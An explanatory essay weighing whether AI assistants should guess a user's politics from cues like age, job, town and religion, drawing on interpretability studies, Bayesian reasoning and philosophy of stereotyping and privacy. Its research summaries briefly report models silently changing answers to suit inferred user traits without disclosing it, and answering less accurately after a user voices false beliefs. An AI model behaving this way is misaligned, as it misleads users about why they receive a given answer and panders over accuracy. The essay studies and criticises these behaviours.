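# Should AI assistants infer a user's politics from demographic cues?

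## What it means for an assistant to guess a user's politics

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude often learn facts about users during a conversation, including their age, job, religion and home town. These facts also help explain how people vote. The language model, the program that writes an assistant's replies, learns from text in which social groups and political views appear together, so it can guess a user's politics even if the user never mentioned them. People disagree about whether it should make such guesses and what it may do with them.

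Suppose a 61-year-old retired bus driver, who lives in a former mining town in South Yorkshire and goes to Mass every week, asks an assistant whether raising the minimum wage is a good idea. She has not mentioned a party, but anyone who follows British politics will begin to form a picture of her. She might vote Labour by family tradition, she might have given up on Labour, or she might be socially conservative because of the church. Some of these hunches conflict, and it is not obvious which of them would count as guessing her politics.

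### How cues reach the model

A demographic cue is anything in a conversation that reveals or suggests a user's age, sex, ethnicity, class, education, religion or place of residence. The plainest cue is a stated fact, such as a user's remark that she drove buses for thirty years. Less directly, her first name suggests her sex and perhaps her generation, the word "nowt" suggests the north of England, and a question about Lent suggests a religion. An app with access to her phone's location can supply the town. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares four cues that researchers commonly use: first names, dialect, earlier dialogue and explicit descriptions of the user. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) treats signs of identity in a person's own earlier messages as the most realistic of the cues it tests, because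 every conversation contains them after the first turn.

Constructed cues are easy to control, but they may be a poor guide to how assistants form guesses in ordinary conversation. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, built 14,000 artificial conversations in which simulated users talked about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits, many of them stereotypes of some group. In one, a user introduced himself as a man and then discussed clothing design, and Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, inferred that he was a woman. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained detectors on conversations that opened with an explicit cue. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the detectors scored 0.98 or better on similar openings but only about 0.4 on the guesses that the same three small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B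 and OLMo-3-7B) formed in natural conversation. An experiment that tells a model "the user is a Catholic" may therefore reveal little about what the model infers when a user mentions Mass in passing.

Assistants can also carry cues from one conversation to the next. Many keep a memory profile, a written summary of facts about the user that the software adds to what the model reads before it answers. In an experiment by Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, the memory was a sentence or two in a hidden message just before the question. Work tools can supply cues too. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues note in *User awareness in frontier models* that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, gives the model a logged-in user's email address. They also used folder names and memory files to convey the user's identity.

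Companies differ in what they keep in a user's profile. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude remembers a user's role and the people and places in the user's life, but leaves out religious beliefs and politics unless the user opts in. For the retired driver, it would probably remember the buses and the town but not the weekly Mass. Because the filter works by topic, it removes an obviously sensitive cue but leaves others that may be just as informative about a vote. It also doesn't apply to the current chat, where the model can see anything she mentions.

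ChatGPT draws on two stores of information, which OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes as details that users have explicitly asked it to remember and information from their past chats. OpenAI also lists files and connected apps among the places where remembered information can be stored. Users cannot easily predict which remarks ChatGPT will save. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) tried to plant political opinions in the memory of ChatGPT 4o by repeating statements up to ten times, but it stored nothing. When they discussed abortion with it instead, it saved a paragraph-long note after eight prompts.

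### Holding a guess, stating it and acting on it

Once a model has received demographic cues, it may form an internal guess about the user's politics, state that guess, or change its answer because of it. Any of these can happen without the others, and much confusion comes from treating evidence of one as evidence of all three.

An assistant's guess about a user's politics is part of its user model, the picture of the user that it carries in a written memory or in its activations, which are the numbers a model computes as it produces each word. Researchers can partly read these numbers. Holmov and colleagues asked three models multiple-choice questions about the user, then trained a small decoder to recover the answers from the activations alone. Political orientation was one of 13 attributes, with the options apolitical, centre, green, left and right. They also decoded the average user across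 their conversations, around whom the models' pictures of particular people cluster. This average user came out as male, European, middle-income and apolitical, though with low confidence on each point. The retired driver is also European but may have little else in common with this default. A user model can be wrong about the person, as Holmov and colleagues warn, so even an accurate decoder shows only what the model guessed.

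An assistant may make a guess about a user without stating it. Neplenbroek and colleagues had simulated users declare a trait and later ask about it directly, with questions such as "What is my race?". Some models would not answer, although their activations still carried the information. If the retired driver asked an assistant which party it thought she supported and it declined to say, she could not tell from the refusal whether its user model contained a guess.

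Implicit personalisation is changing an answer to suit traits that the model has inferred and the user has not asked it to consider. The phrase has been in use at least since *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (2024), an early systematic study, but researchers use it differently. Neplenbroek and colleagues apply it to the inference itself, whereas Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, apply it to the altered answer. The second, narrower sense is more useful here because the altered answer is what reaches the user.

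An assistant's guess about a user can change its answer without appearing in it. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message written entirely in English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated the model's activations into text and found references to a Russian-speaking user well before the reply began. These translations often get details wrong, but the team later found faulty training data that would explain the behaviour, in which foreign-language prompts had been translated into English but their replies had not.

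A difference inside the model when a user gives demographic cues is some evidence that its answer will change, but a poor measure of how much. Yan and colleagues asked five fairly small open models to recommend films after pairs of conversations that differed only in whether they contained cues to race, gender or age. In the conditions where recommendations changed most, the size of the change correlated with the size of the internal difference, with correlations as high as 0.87. But cues typical of White users produced no significant change in any of the five models. When two kinds of cue appeared together, their internal signals largely added up, but the change in recommendations was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the separate changes.

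A user also can't count on the model to disclose the shift. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the identities of well-known AI researchers, among others, and found small but consistent changes in behaviour. The models' written reasoning mentioned a recognisable user in 118 of 14,066 trials. The experiment concerned famous individuals, so it is evidence about disclosure but not about demographic groups.

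An assistant might guess that the retired driver votes Labour and still give her the same answer it gives everyone. It might open with "as a Labour supporter, you may feel", which would be presumptuous but easy to correct. Or it might put the gains to low-paid workers first and the risks to small employers in the last line, without telling her that another user would see a different order. She could not object to this because she would not know it had happened.

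### A party, a leaning or an opinion

A user's politics could mean the party she votes for, her place on a scale from left to right, or her view on the question she asked. A guess about one of these is only weak evidence about the others. She might vote Labour and oppose abortion, or vote for a right-wing party and want a much higher minimum wage. The 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union divided voters within parties, so an assistant that correctly guessed her vote in it still wouldn't know which party she supports.

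Researchers' labels can hide these jumps. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu gave ChatGPT 4o their users' positions on gun rights, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, and treated each set of four as the outlook of a Republican or a Democratic voter. That shortcut is reasonable in the United States, where these opinions tend to go together, but it would be a bad one for a Catholic trade unionist in South Yorkshire. If she asked about the minimum wage, the most important guess would be about her opinion on wages, and her age, church and town are only indirect evidence of that.

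The evidence for a guess matters as much as what is being guessed. If she had written that she would never forgive the Conservatives for closing the pits, the assistant would be drawing on a political statement. Instead, it has only her demographics and the topic of her question, and people of all political views ask about the minimum wage. The distinction between these kinds of evidence is worth making, even though it is not always clear. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that models can infer political alignment even from talk that is not openly political.

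Hagar tested both sorts of evidence in October 2026 on three OpenAI models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra) and three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5). The models answered questions about the American midterm elections from a fixed set of search results. A memory that the user "identifies as a Republican" shifted the leading citations to the right, by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. Memories that the user was a college professor, a heavily Democratic occupation, or a real estate broker, a heavily Republican one, made no significant difference. The models may have drawn no political inference from the occupation, or they may have drawn one and not used it; the citations alone don't show which.

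### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

To guess a user's politics from a demographic group, an assistant needs to know what share of the group votes for a given party. That is easy to confuse with the share of the party's voters who belong to the group. Stereotypes of parties tend to be about the second share, and people often overestimate how many of a party's supporters fit its stereotype.

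In a hypothetical electorate of 10,000 voters, Party A wins 4,000 votes, or 40%, and no rival gets more than 35%. Half the voters, 5,000, are over 55, and 2,200 of them choose Party A. Most of Party A's voters are therefore over 55 (2,200 of 4,000, or 55%), but most voters over 55 choose another party (2,800 of 5,000, or 56%). Someone who hears that Party A is "the party of the over-55s" and concludes that a 61-year-old probably votes for it is mistaken.

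The opposite error is also possible. Say 200 of the 10,000 go to Mass weekly and 110 of them vote for Party A. The party wins 55% of these Mass-goers, but they make up less than 3% of its voters, so few people would think of it as a Catholic party.

Bayes' rule connects the two shares. With the vertical bar read as "among", it states:

P(party | group) = P(group | party) × P(party) ÷ P(group)

Mass-goers make up 2.75% of Party A's voters and 2% of the electorate, and 40% of the electorate votes for Party A. The rule therefore gives 0.0275 × 0.40 ÷ 0.02 = 0.55, which matches the 55% from the direct count. The rule also shows how far a cue should move a guess. Mass-goers are 1.375 times as common among Party A's voters as in the electorate, so learning that someone goes to Mass should raise the estimate by that factor, from 40% to 55%.

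Using a second cue, such as her living in a former mining town, is harder because the guesser needs to know how Mass-goers in such towns vote, not just how Mass-goers vote and how residents of mining towns vote. If the two groups overlap, or if churchgoers in those towns differ from churchgoers elsewhere, a guesser who treats the cues as independent can count the same evidence twice and be far too confident.

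### Accuracy, baseline and calibration

Accuracy is the share of guesses that are right. It means little on its own, because a guesser can be right quite often without knowing anything about the person. The baseline is the accuracy such a guesser can get, usually by naming the largest party every time. In the imaginary electorate, the baseline is 40%. Where one party takes 70% of the vote, a system with 72% accuracy is barely better than the baseline.

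A cue raises accuracy only when it changes which party is the best guess. In the imaginary electorate, someone who knows nothing about a voter should guess Party A. Someone who knows that the voter goes to Mass should also guess Party A, but with more confidence, so the cue is informative without making the guesses more accurate.

Calibration measures how closely a system's stated confidence matches its results. If a system is calibrated, its guesses at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Suppose two systems each guess the votes of 100 Mass-goers, and both name Party A every time, one with 55% confidence and the other with 90%. If 55 of those people voted for Party A, the two systems are equally accurate, but only the first is calibrated. The second is stereotyping in the sense that it treats a real group tendency as much stronger than it is. Even the calibrated system would tailor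 its answers wrongly for 45 of the 100 people if it treated everyone as a Party A supporter.

### Three positions

One position is that an assistant should use whatever cues the retired driver has given to guess her politics and make its answer on the minimum wage more useful to her. Another is that it should never guess, however strong the evidence, because inferring her politics is not its business. The third is that it should take account of political views she has stated but infer nothing about her politics from her age, her old job, her town or her church.

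## The case for guessing and adapting

People who explain things for a living fit the explanation to the listener. A union official talking to bus drivers about the minimum wage will probably start with shift rates and overtime, and will start somewhere else with economists. The official doesn't need to question either audience first. On this view, an assistant that knows it is answering a retired driver in a former mining town should adapt its answer to her in the same way. If her likely politics affect what she wants from the answer, it should use its best guess about those too.

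Most of the arguments for this view come from writing on other subjects, including chatbots that learn a user's tastes, insurance premiums and bans on pit bulls. None of the writers proposes that an assistant should work out how someone votes.

The argument from ordinary conversation comes from pragmatics, the study of how context shapes what people mean and understand. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) point out that speakers use what they infer about each other's background to choose which new information to give and how to order the evidence. They cite an experiment in which users were more satisfied when an AI system gave more selective explanations. Greater satisfaction doesn't establish greater understanding, but selective explanations could plausibly help with understanding too, because a reader who finds her own concerns in the first paragraph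 is more likely to read to the end.

Guessing from cues in the conversation also spares users some of the work of giving explicit feedback. The same four researchers observe in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (2024) that giving such feedback burdens users, and that the burden may fall hardest on minority communities because the standard product fits them worst.

### The reader a model has by default

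An assistant that ignores a user's demographic cues still reflects somebody's preferences, because developers tune language models on people's ratings of sample answers. Kirk and colleagues criticise this as a "tyranny of the crowdworker", since the raters typically numbered fewer than 100 and lived mostly in the United States. In one project they cite, about 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data, and in another, five contractors produced half. They argue that such a model is already personalised, but to people the user has never met. Those projects predate 2023, but the argument does not depend on the exact numbers.

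Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, add that training a model towards the average preference treats disagreement between people as noise. They cite studies from 2022 and 2023 in which many models' perspectives leaned male, White, American, liberal and wealthy. If a model's default perspective is that far from the South Yorkshire driver's, an answer given without guessing is still slanted, and the driver is left to deal with the mismatch.

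This is a good argument against complacency about defaults, but a weaker one for guessing, because a developer can also change the default. Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways for a model to serve people who disagree:

- An Overton-pluralistic model sets out all the reasonable answers to a question, meaning those with some evidence behind them or substantial public support.
- A steerable model answers from a perspective that someone has specified.
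- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

The last is useful for simulating a survey but does little to help an individual user. If 55% of weekly Mass-goers wanted a higher minimum wage, the model would support the increase in 55% of its conversations with them and oppose it in the rest, regardless of what each Mass-goer thought.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) groups personalisation with steerable models. Formally, a steerable model takes a question *x* and an attribute *a*, and returns an answer that faithfully reflects *a*. This definition leaves open where *a* comes from, but *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes the method as conditioning on explicit user attributes, which would cover "I'm a socialist" and exclude a guess based on a postcode. Sorensen and colleagues themselves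 warn that broadly defined attributes ("Catholic" would be one) can flatten the people they are meant to represent.

An Overton-pluralistic answer doesn't depend on any attribute of the user. The driver would get the main arguments for and against a higher minimum wage, and so would everyone else. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give such answers, where an earlier method combined several models. But someone must decide which answers are reasonable, and a careless choice gives fringe claims the same weight as mainstream ones. The answers also run long, and a defender of adaptation could object that a good explainer would have shortened a full survey of opinion for the driver.

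### Schauer's defence of generalisation

In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer (2003) disputes the common view that judging someone by her group is wrong in itself, even when the judgement is favourable. He separates generalisations with no factual basis ("Capricorns are self-confident") from those that are true of a group more often than of others, though not of every member. Pit bulls are his standard example of the second kind. Most of them never hurt anyone, but the breed is more dangerous than most breeds. If Mass-goers really do tend to favour one party, saying so would be a generalisation of this kind, and Schauer would see nothing improper in noticing the tendency.

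His sharper point is that direct evidence, the alternative to generalising, can be less reliable and itself rests on generalisation. *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), a draft chapter of the book, begins with a bus forcing a woman off a Massachusetts road at night in 1941. Only one company had a licence to run buses on that route, but the court would not let a jury hear her case because she had no direct evidence of whose bus it was. If she had claimed to glimpse the company's name through fog, without her glasses, the same court would almost certainly have let the jury decide, although such a sighting could well be less reliable than the licence. A blind witness who identifies a bus by its sound is also generalising, because the witness relies on the fact that most such sounds have come from buses in the past.

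Schauer borrows an example from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman to show how badly people weigh the two sorts of evidence. In a town where 85% of taxis are green and 15% are blue, a witness who is right 80% of the time says that a blue taxi caused an accident. Out of 100 such accidents, green taxis would cause 85, and the witness would wrongly call 17 of them blue. Blue taxis would cause 15, and the witness would correctly call 12 of them blue. So 17 of the 29 "blue" reports, or 59%, would be wrong. Similarly, if the driver complains about union leaders in a chat, the value of that complaint as personal evidence of a right-wing vote depends on how many Labour voters in her position complain too.

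This reasoning defends group evidence in general, but it doesn't show that any particular guesser uses it well. Schauer told the *Harvard Gazette* in *Schauer: Profiling can be a useful investigative tool* (2003) that a good profile uses several factors and valid statistics, and that people overuse traits that are easy to see. Airport staff, for example, might notice one passenger's ethnicity and miss that the next passenger is a paroled bomb-maker. In a conversation, a first name or a mention of Mass is just as conspicuous, and may distract an assistant from less noticeable facts that predict politics better. Schauer also accepts in the book that even a statistically sound generalisation must sometimes give way to justice, which is the starting point for the moral objections to guessing.

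The philosopher Hinsch, in *Differences That Make a Difference* (2022), thinks that computational profiling may protect fairness better than human judgement does, because it need not rely on human stereotypes or sparse data. That may hold for a statistical model fitted to good records, but language models can absorb human stereotypes, as Neplenbroek and colleagues found with the man who discussed clothing design. An insurer can also check its premiums against its claims, whereas an assistant's guesses about how users vote have usually not been checked against how they actually voted.

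### When a guess is worth acting on

Schauer argues that generalisations do the most damage when a decision is all or nothing. He discusses a puzzle by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen in which 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 bought tickets. Each spectator is slightly more likely than not to have sneaked in, and a court must make any one of them pay in full or not at all. A statistician would charge everybody about half the ticket price. An assistant can often compromise in a similar way. It can discuss low-paid workers first, because the driver probably cares about them, and still present small employers' concerns fairly.

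Whether to adapt at all then depends on what there is to gain and lose. Let *p* be the probability that the guess is right, *b* the benefit of adapting to a correct guess, and *h* the harm of adapting to a wrong one, both measured against the answer she would otherwise have received. The expected gain is

*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *h*

and it is positive only when

*p* > *h* ÷ (*b* + *h*).

*Decision curve analysis revisited* explains how doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. The table below applies this rule to three illustrative ratios of harm to benefit. The last column uses the imaginary Mass-goers, 55% of whom vote for Party A.

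| Harm of a wrong guess | Guess must be right more than | Expected gain at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the benefit | 50% of the time | +0.10*b* |
| Twice the benefit | 67% of the time | −0.35*b* |
| Four times the benefit | 80% of the time | −1.25*b* |

The guess about the Mass-goer is worth making only if a wrong guess does no more harm than a right one does good, or only slightly more. A badly calibrated system that is 90% sure but right 55% of the time would appear to clear all three thresholds, but would do more harm than good at two of them. Only measurement can show how often a real profile supports a guess that is at least 67% likely to be right.

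The formula can favour adaptation more than it first appears to. If harm and benefit start out equal, and a smaller change, such as reordering the points, keeps 80% of the benefit while halving the harm, the threshold falls from 50% to 38%. The assistant should then adapt even if its guess has only a 40% chance of being right. But *b* also shrinks if the standard answer improves. Starting again from equal harm and benefit, halving the benefit alone raises the threshold from 50% to 67%. A developer who corrects the standard answer's assumptions about its reader therefore removes part of the reason for guessing.

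The assistant can also ask. In the late 1990s, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied this kind of reasoning to office software at Microsoft. The program would act when confident of what the user wanted, ask when less sure, and otherwise stay out of the way. A question takes the user only a moment, but the harm from a silent guess about her politics is harder to estimate. *Decision curve analysis revisited* treats the ratio of harm to benefit as subjective, varying from patient to patient. A patient can tell her doctor how she weighs the two, but the driver cannot do the same because nobody has mentioned the risk to her.

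### What to count as benefit and harm

In *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, Jin, Heil and colleagues propose a fuller test for each case. They ask whether the adapted answer does more good than the plain one, whether using the inferred trait breaks any law or regulation, and whether people would accept the practice after public discussion, with users informed and asked for consent. Only the first question fits into the formula. To answer it, they would count short-term and long-term effects on both the user and other people, and would separate how satisfied the user feels from how much she benefits. Even an accurate guess about the driver's vote is hard to square with the consent requirement if the assistant makes it silently.

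They tried the framework on three cases, using GPT-4 and several other models, all now old. In the first, British or American spelling in a question changed the answers of all seven models. The researchers consider this good for the user, since someone who asks about the "colour" of a football probably means a black-and-white soccer ball. In the second, they compared the quality of essays the models wrote from prompts in standard American English, African-American English and the English of second-language speakers. Lower quality for some groups would plainly be wrong. The researchers report a disparity in only one model, Alpaca, although by their own significance threshold five of the other six show one too.

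The third case is closest to politics. A simulated user stated a true or false belief and then asked about something else. For example, a user who said that the earth is flat might ask whether vaccines cause autism. GPT-4 answered correctly about 89% of the time after a true belief and about 82% after a false one. Jin and colleagues call the ethics of this mixed, because the user may be pleased while society is worse off. But if an assistant is meant to be useful, a user who gets a false answer about vaccines seems worse off too, even if she likes the answer.

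The favourable first case raises more concern than the football example suggests, because 409 of its 1,650 questions are about politics, including one on whether George W. Bush took European interests into account. On those questions, adapting to British spelling means giving the answer that British survey respondents gave. The data therefore includes guesses about a user's opinions from a demographic cue as well as guesses about which sport they have in mind.

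### Adapting the wording or the politics

Kirk and colleagues (2023) distinguish between adapting to a user's preferences about style, such as length and formality, to background knowledge about the user, and to the user's values or ideology. The first two help a lot with the driver's question. The assistant can drop the jargon, use the British minimum wage rather than the American one, and take its example from a bus depot. It can mention that higher wages may raise the price of home care, which a 61-year-old might want to know whatever her party. None of this requires guessing how she votes, and a mistake is easy to correct because she can say if she finds the depot example patronising.

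Adapting to her values is different because it changes what she learns about the question itself. The assistant might lead with the case for a rise because she is probably Labour, or soften the evidence on job losses. This helps her less than it seems to, since she can recognise an argument she agrees with wherever it appears in the answer, and she may never see the one she would have found convincing. In their 2024 paper, Kirk and colleagues propose giving users complete freedom over things like reading level and style, while letting companies decide how far a model may adopt a political outlook. Even then, they envisage the user choosing the outlook, and they list assumptions based on demographics among the risks.

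The line between adapting wording and adapting politics is not perfectly clear. Even the choice of example nudges the reader one way if an assistant illustrates the minimum wage with a struggling café owner, and the other way if it uses a night cleaner. A developer can check for this by changing the cues and comparing the answers. The assistant has adapted only its wording if the café becomes a bus depot but the arguments keep their content and weight. If the paragraph on job losses disappears, the assistant has adapted its politics, and the guess behind the change has to meet the higher thresholds.

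## The case against guessing, even when the guess is likely to be right

Suppose the retired driver does vote Labour, and an assistant worked this out from her old job, her town and her church. Some philosophers would say that the assistant may still have wronged her. In *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?*, Beeghly argues that theorists should drop the common explanation that stereotypes are objectionable because they are false. If Beeghly is right, making guesses more accurate won't answer every objection to guessing.

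Four arguments might explain what is wrong with guessing a user's politics, even correctly. Their defenders were mostly writing about racism, lawsuits or data analysis, so the arguments have to be extended somewhat to cover a user's question about the minimum wage.

### Treating her as an individual

In *Differences That Make a Difference*, Hinsch imagines an ambitious young woman who has never considered leaving a job to raise children. "Don't judge me by my group!" she might urge an employer. The driver could say the same to an assistant:

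1. An assistant ought to treat each user as an individual.
2. An assistant that infers a user's politics from her social groups does not treat her as an individual.
3. So an assistant ought not to infer a user's politics from her social groups, even correctly.

The problem is premise 2, because, as Schauer argues, even direct evidence about a person rests on generalisation. For the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, treating someone as an individual means relying on the right kind and amount of evidence about her, which can include group statistics. On that account, an assistant fails to treat the driver as an individual if it focuses on her religion and overlooks the other things she has told it. But the assistant could then treat her more as an individual by collecting more facts about her, which is awkward for anyone who dislikes profiling.

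Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, connects the requirement with autonomy, a person's capacity to direct her own life. He thinks it calls for a kind of respect that is compatible with generalising about people. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, he argues that even inferences from race need not be disrespectful and that respect can sometimes require them. His account can therefore explain why some guesses are insulting without ruling out guessing in general. If the driver mentions that she left her union over a strike she opposed, an assistant that still treats her as a typical union voter gives more weight to her job than to her own decision.

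Whether the assistant has stereotyped the driver depends partly on the definition. Beeghly (2015), in *What is a Stereotype?*, defends a descriptive definition, which leaves open whether stereotyping is wrong. A calibrated guess that she is somewhat more likely than average to vote Labour may be stereotyping in this sense, but it doesn't exaggerate a group tendency or treat it as settling her views.

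On the autonomy account, an assistant that guesses the driver's politics shows her little disrespect if it would readily drop the guess. Opening with "as a Labour supporter, you may feel" is ruder, because she should be the one to say what her politics are. Silently moving the evidence on job losses to the last line is worse than either, because the assistant has then acted on a prediction of her judgement before she could make one.

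### A belief that wrongs her

The driver might also object to what the assistant thinks of her, regardless of how it acts. Basu and Schroeder (2018), in *Doxastic Wronging*, defend the idea that people can wrong each other by what they believe. They define a doxastic wrong as a wrong to a particular person that lies in the belief itself, not in anything the believer does before or afterwards, and that comes from the belief's content, apart from any effects. In their example, a recovering alcoholic, eight months sober, gets through a reception without a drink, but another guest spills wine on the alcoholic's sleeve. At home, the spouse smells it and assumes a relapse. If the spouse apologised for the look on her face but still believed there had been a relapse, the apology would seem insincere.

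The spouse does have some evidence, and if evidence justifies a belief, it is hard to see how holding it can wrong anyone. People don't normally owe an apology for something they had good enough reason to do. A man who misses lunch with a friend because his father is dying has broken a promise but has not wronged his friend.

Basu and Schroeder answer with moral encroachment, the view that the moral stakes of a belief raise the evidence needed to hold it. A smell of wine might justify the belief that a stranger had been drinking, but not the belief that one's spouse had relapsed. Basu (2020), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, keeps the two ideas apart, since moral encroachment is about when a belief is justified and doxastic wronging is about the part that beliefs play in relationships. Together they yield an argument against guessing:

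1. A belief about a person can wrong her, whatever the believer does with it.
2. A belief that might wrong someone needs more evidence than a harmless belief.
3. A user's job, town and church do not supply that much evidence about her politics.
4. So an assistant that believes on this evidence that she votes Labour has an unjustified belief and may wrong her, even if she does vote Labour.

Most of the support for premise 2 comes from cases about race. In *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, Gardiner recounts how the Black historian John Hope Franklin hosted a party at his Washington club, where a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Almost all the attendants were Black and few members were, so her assumption was statistically likely to be right. Basu and Schroeder hold that she needed more evidence because a mistake of this kind adds to a long history of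 injustice. On Sarah Moss's version of moral encroachment, the woman needed to rule out the possibility that Franklin was a member, because moral considerations made that possibility relevant. Renée Bolinger distinguishes permissible signals, such as an attendant's uniform, from impermissible ones, such as race.

Basu also argues, in Gardiner's account, that it is a moral mistake to treat people as objects of study and prediction, as Sherlock Holmes does, even when the conclusion is harmless or flattering. The examples include deducing what someone ate for breakfast and predicting that an African American scholar has probably read *The New Jim Crow*. An assistant that works out the driver's vote from her dialect and her parish would make the same mistake.

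Gardiner defends the rival view that only evidence affects whether a belief is justified (evidentialism), and shows that moral encroachment has strange results. Moss allows the belief that a randomly chosen person probably has brown eyes, because most people do. Racism in the justice system makes brown eyes even more common among prisoners, so there is stronger evidence for the same belief about a randomly chosen prisoner. But being in prison is morally significant, which raises the stakes, so under moral encroachment the belief with stronger evidence may be the unjustified one.

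Politics makes the difficulty worse, because people disagree about which political beliefs are insulting. "She votes Conservative" might be an insult in a former mining town and a compliment ten miles away, and it would be odd if believing it required more evidence in one place than in the other. An assistant that inferred attractive opinions but not unattractive ones, on equally good evidence, would also end up with a distorted model of the user. Gardiner makes a similar point about a teacher who believes that half the class will do better than average but won't form a view about the rest.

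An evidentialist can still take the moral stakes seriously by applying them to conduct. In the rule for when to adapt, the stakes raise *h*, the harm of a wrong guess, without changing the probability that the guess is right. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* goes further and denies that beliefs in themselves ever wrong anyone. This seems the better account of the belief that the driver votes Labour, since she shares that vote with millions of people and may be proud of it. The argument from doxastic wronging is stronger against a guess that she must dislike immigrants because she is working-class and lives where she does.

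If the argument succeeds, the guess is morally wrong even if the assistant never uses it, so removing the phrase "as a Labour supporter" might not be enough. A developer could train an assistant to apologise for the phrase and leave the guess in its memory profile, which would be like the spouse's apology for the look on her face.

### Group statistics as evidence about one person

The court in Schauer's bus case refused to find a company liable just because it was the only one licensed on the route. *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) presents a cleaner version of the problem. Mrs Smith swerves to avoid a weaving taxi, hits a parked car and breaks both legs. She knows that it was a taxi and that the town has only two taxi firms, Red Cab and Green Cab. In MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the article, Red Cab has 60% of the taxis. A civil court needs only a probability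 above 50%, so Mrs Smith seems to have proved her case against Red Cab. But if the court used this reasoning in 100 such accidents, Red Cab would pay for all of them, including the 40 or so that Green Cab caused.

Thomson suggests that Mrs Smith lacks individualised evidence, meaning evidence with a suitable causal connection to the fact in dispute. A witness who saw a red taxi would supply it, because the taxi's colour would help to explain the report. Red Cab's share of the market would be 60% whichever taxi had caused the accident. The corresponding argument about the driver is:

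1. A belief about what a particular person thinks needs evidence with a suitable causal connection to that person's opinion.
2. "Most people like her vote Labour" has no such connection to her opinion.
3. So this statistic cannot justify the belief that she votes Labour, however large the majority.

A remark such as "I'll never forgive the Conservatives for closing the pits" would be individualised evidence, because her opinion explains why she made it. Her job and her church are harder to classify, because thirty years in a unionised workforce or a lifetime of sermons may have shaped how she votes. The size of a taxi fleet, by contrast, did not help cause Mrs Smith's accident. The MIT notes allow for several kinds of causal connection, so premise 2 may be too strong. Still, the fact that a union influences many of its members does not show that it influenced the driver.

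*Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* points out that courts accept statistical evidence in lawsuits over harm from toxic substances, so they have no general ban on it. In *Just probabilities*, Lee‐Stronach (2024) argues that legal standards of proof are thresholds of probability, but uses Thomson's causal analysis to argue that this would not make bare statistics sufficient for liability.

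Gardiner's reply is simpler and matters more for an assistant. If 95% of the birds in an aviary are yellow and one has died, a visitor may conclude that a yellow bird probably died, but not that a yellow bird died. Nobody's dignity depends on the bird's colour, so the difference between these conclusions isn't a moral one. Similarly, "most people like her vote Labour" can support the belief that the driver probably votes Labour, but not that she does, and only if the statistic is sound and the assistant knows nothing else relevant to her vote. An assistant doesn't have to go beyond "probably", unlike a court that must decide whether Red Cab pays.

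According to *Statistical resentment*, knowing that 95% of your co-workers badmouth each other can never make it appropriate to resent a particular colleague, though a reliable friend's report could. Similarly, even if 95% of the driver's neighbours opposed a rise in the minimum wage, an assistant would not be justified in reproaching her for that view. Nor would it be justified in a milder response, such as adding a defensive paragraph to answer an objection she has not raised. An assistant that kept the 95% figure in mind without acting on it would not be making this mistake.

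### Opinions she has not disclosed

In 2014 the British and Irish charity Samaritans, which runs a suicide-prevention helpline, launched an app called Radar. Twitter users could sign up for alerts when people they followed posted something that suggested distress. The people being monitored received no notice. Samaritans said privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public, but after an outcry it withdrew the app within nine days. Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, use the episode to argue that privacy can cover facts that others infer from public information.

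They are replying to Thomson, who had argued in the 1970s that people can give up their privacy rights by accident. Rumbold and Wilson answer that waiving a right takes an intention. They imagine Annabel, an actress who publishes her DNA to encourage medical research and does not realise that it reveals a rare disorder. A researcher who spots the disorder and tells the newspapers violates her right to privacy, although she published the data herself. Applied to the driver, the argument runs:

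1. People have a right to reasonable control over private facts about themselves, and they waive it only intentionally.
2. A user who mentions her job, town and church does not intend to reveal her politics.
3. So an assistant that has reason to think she wants to keep her politics private infringes her right if it infers them.

Rumbold and Wilson accept that this has surprising consequences. If Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party and tried to deduce her illness from her stories, he would infringe her right before telling anyone. They soften the claim in three ways:

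- An infringement can be justified overall, as when someone tells the family that a sister has lost her job so that they can help her.
- The duty lapses when a person cannot help drawing the conclusion. Anyone who tastes a friend's bad coq au vin will know that he did not spend the summer training as a chef.
- The duty covers only facts that there is reason to think the person wants to keep private.

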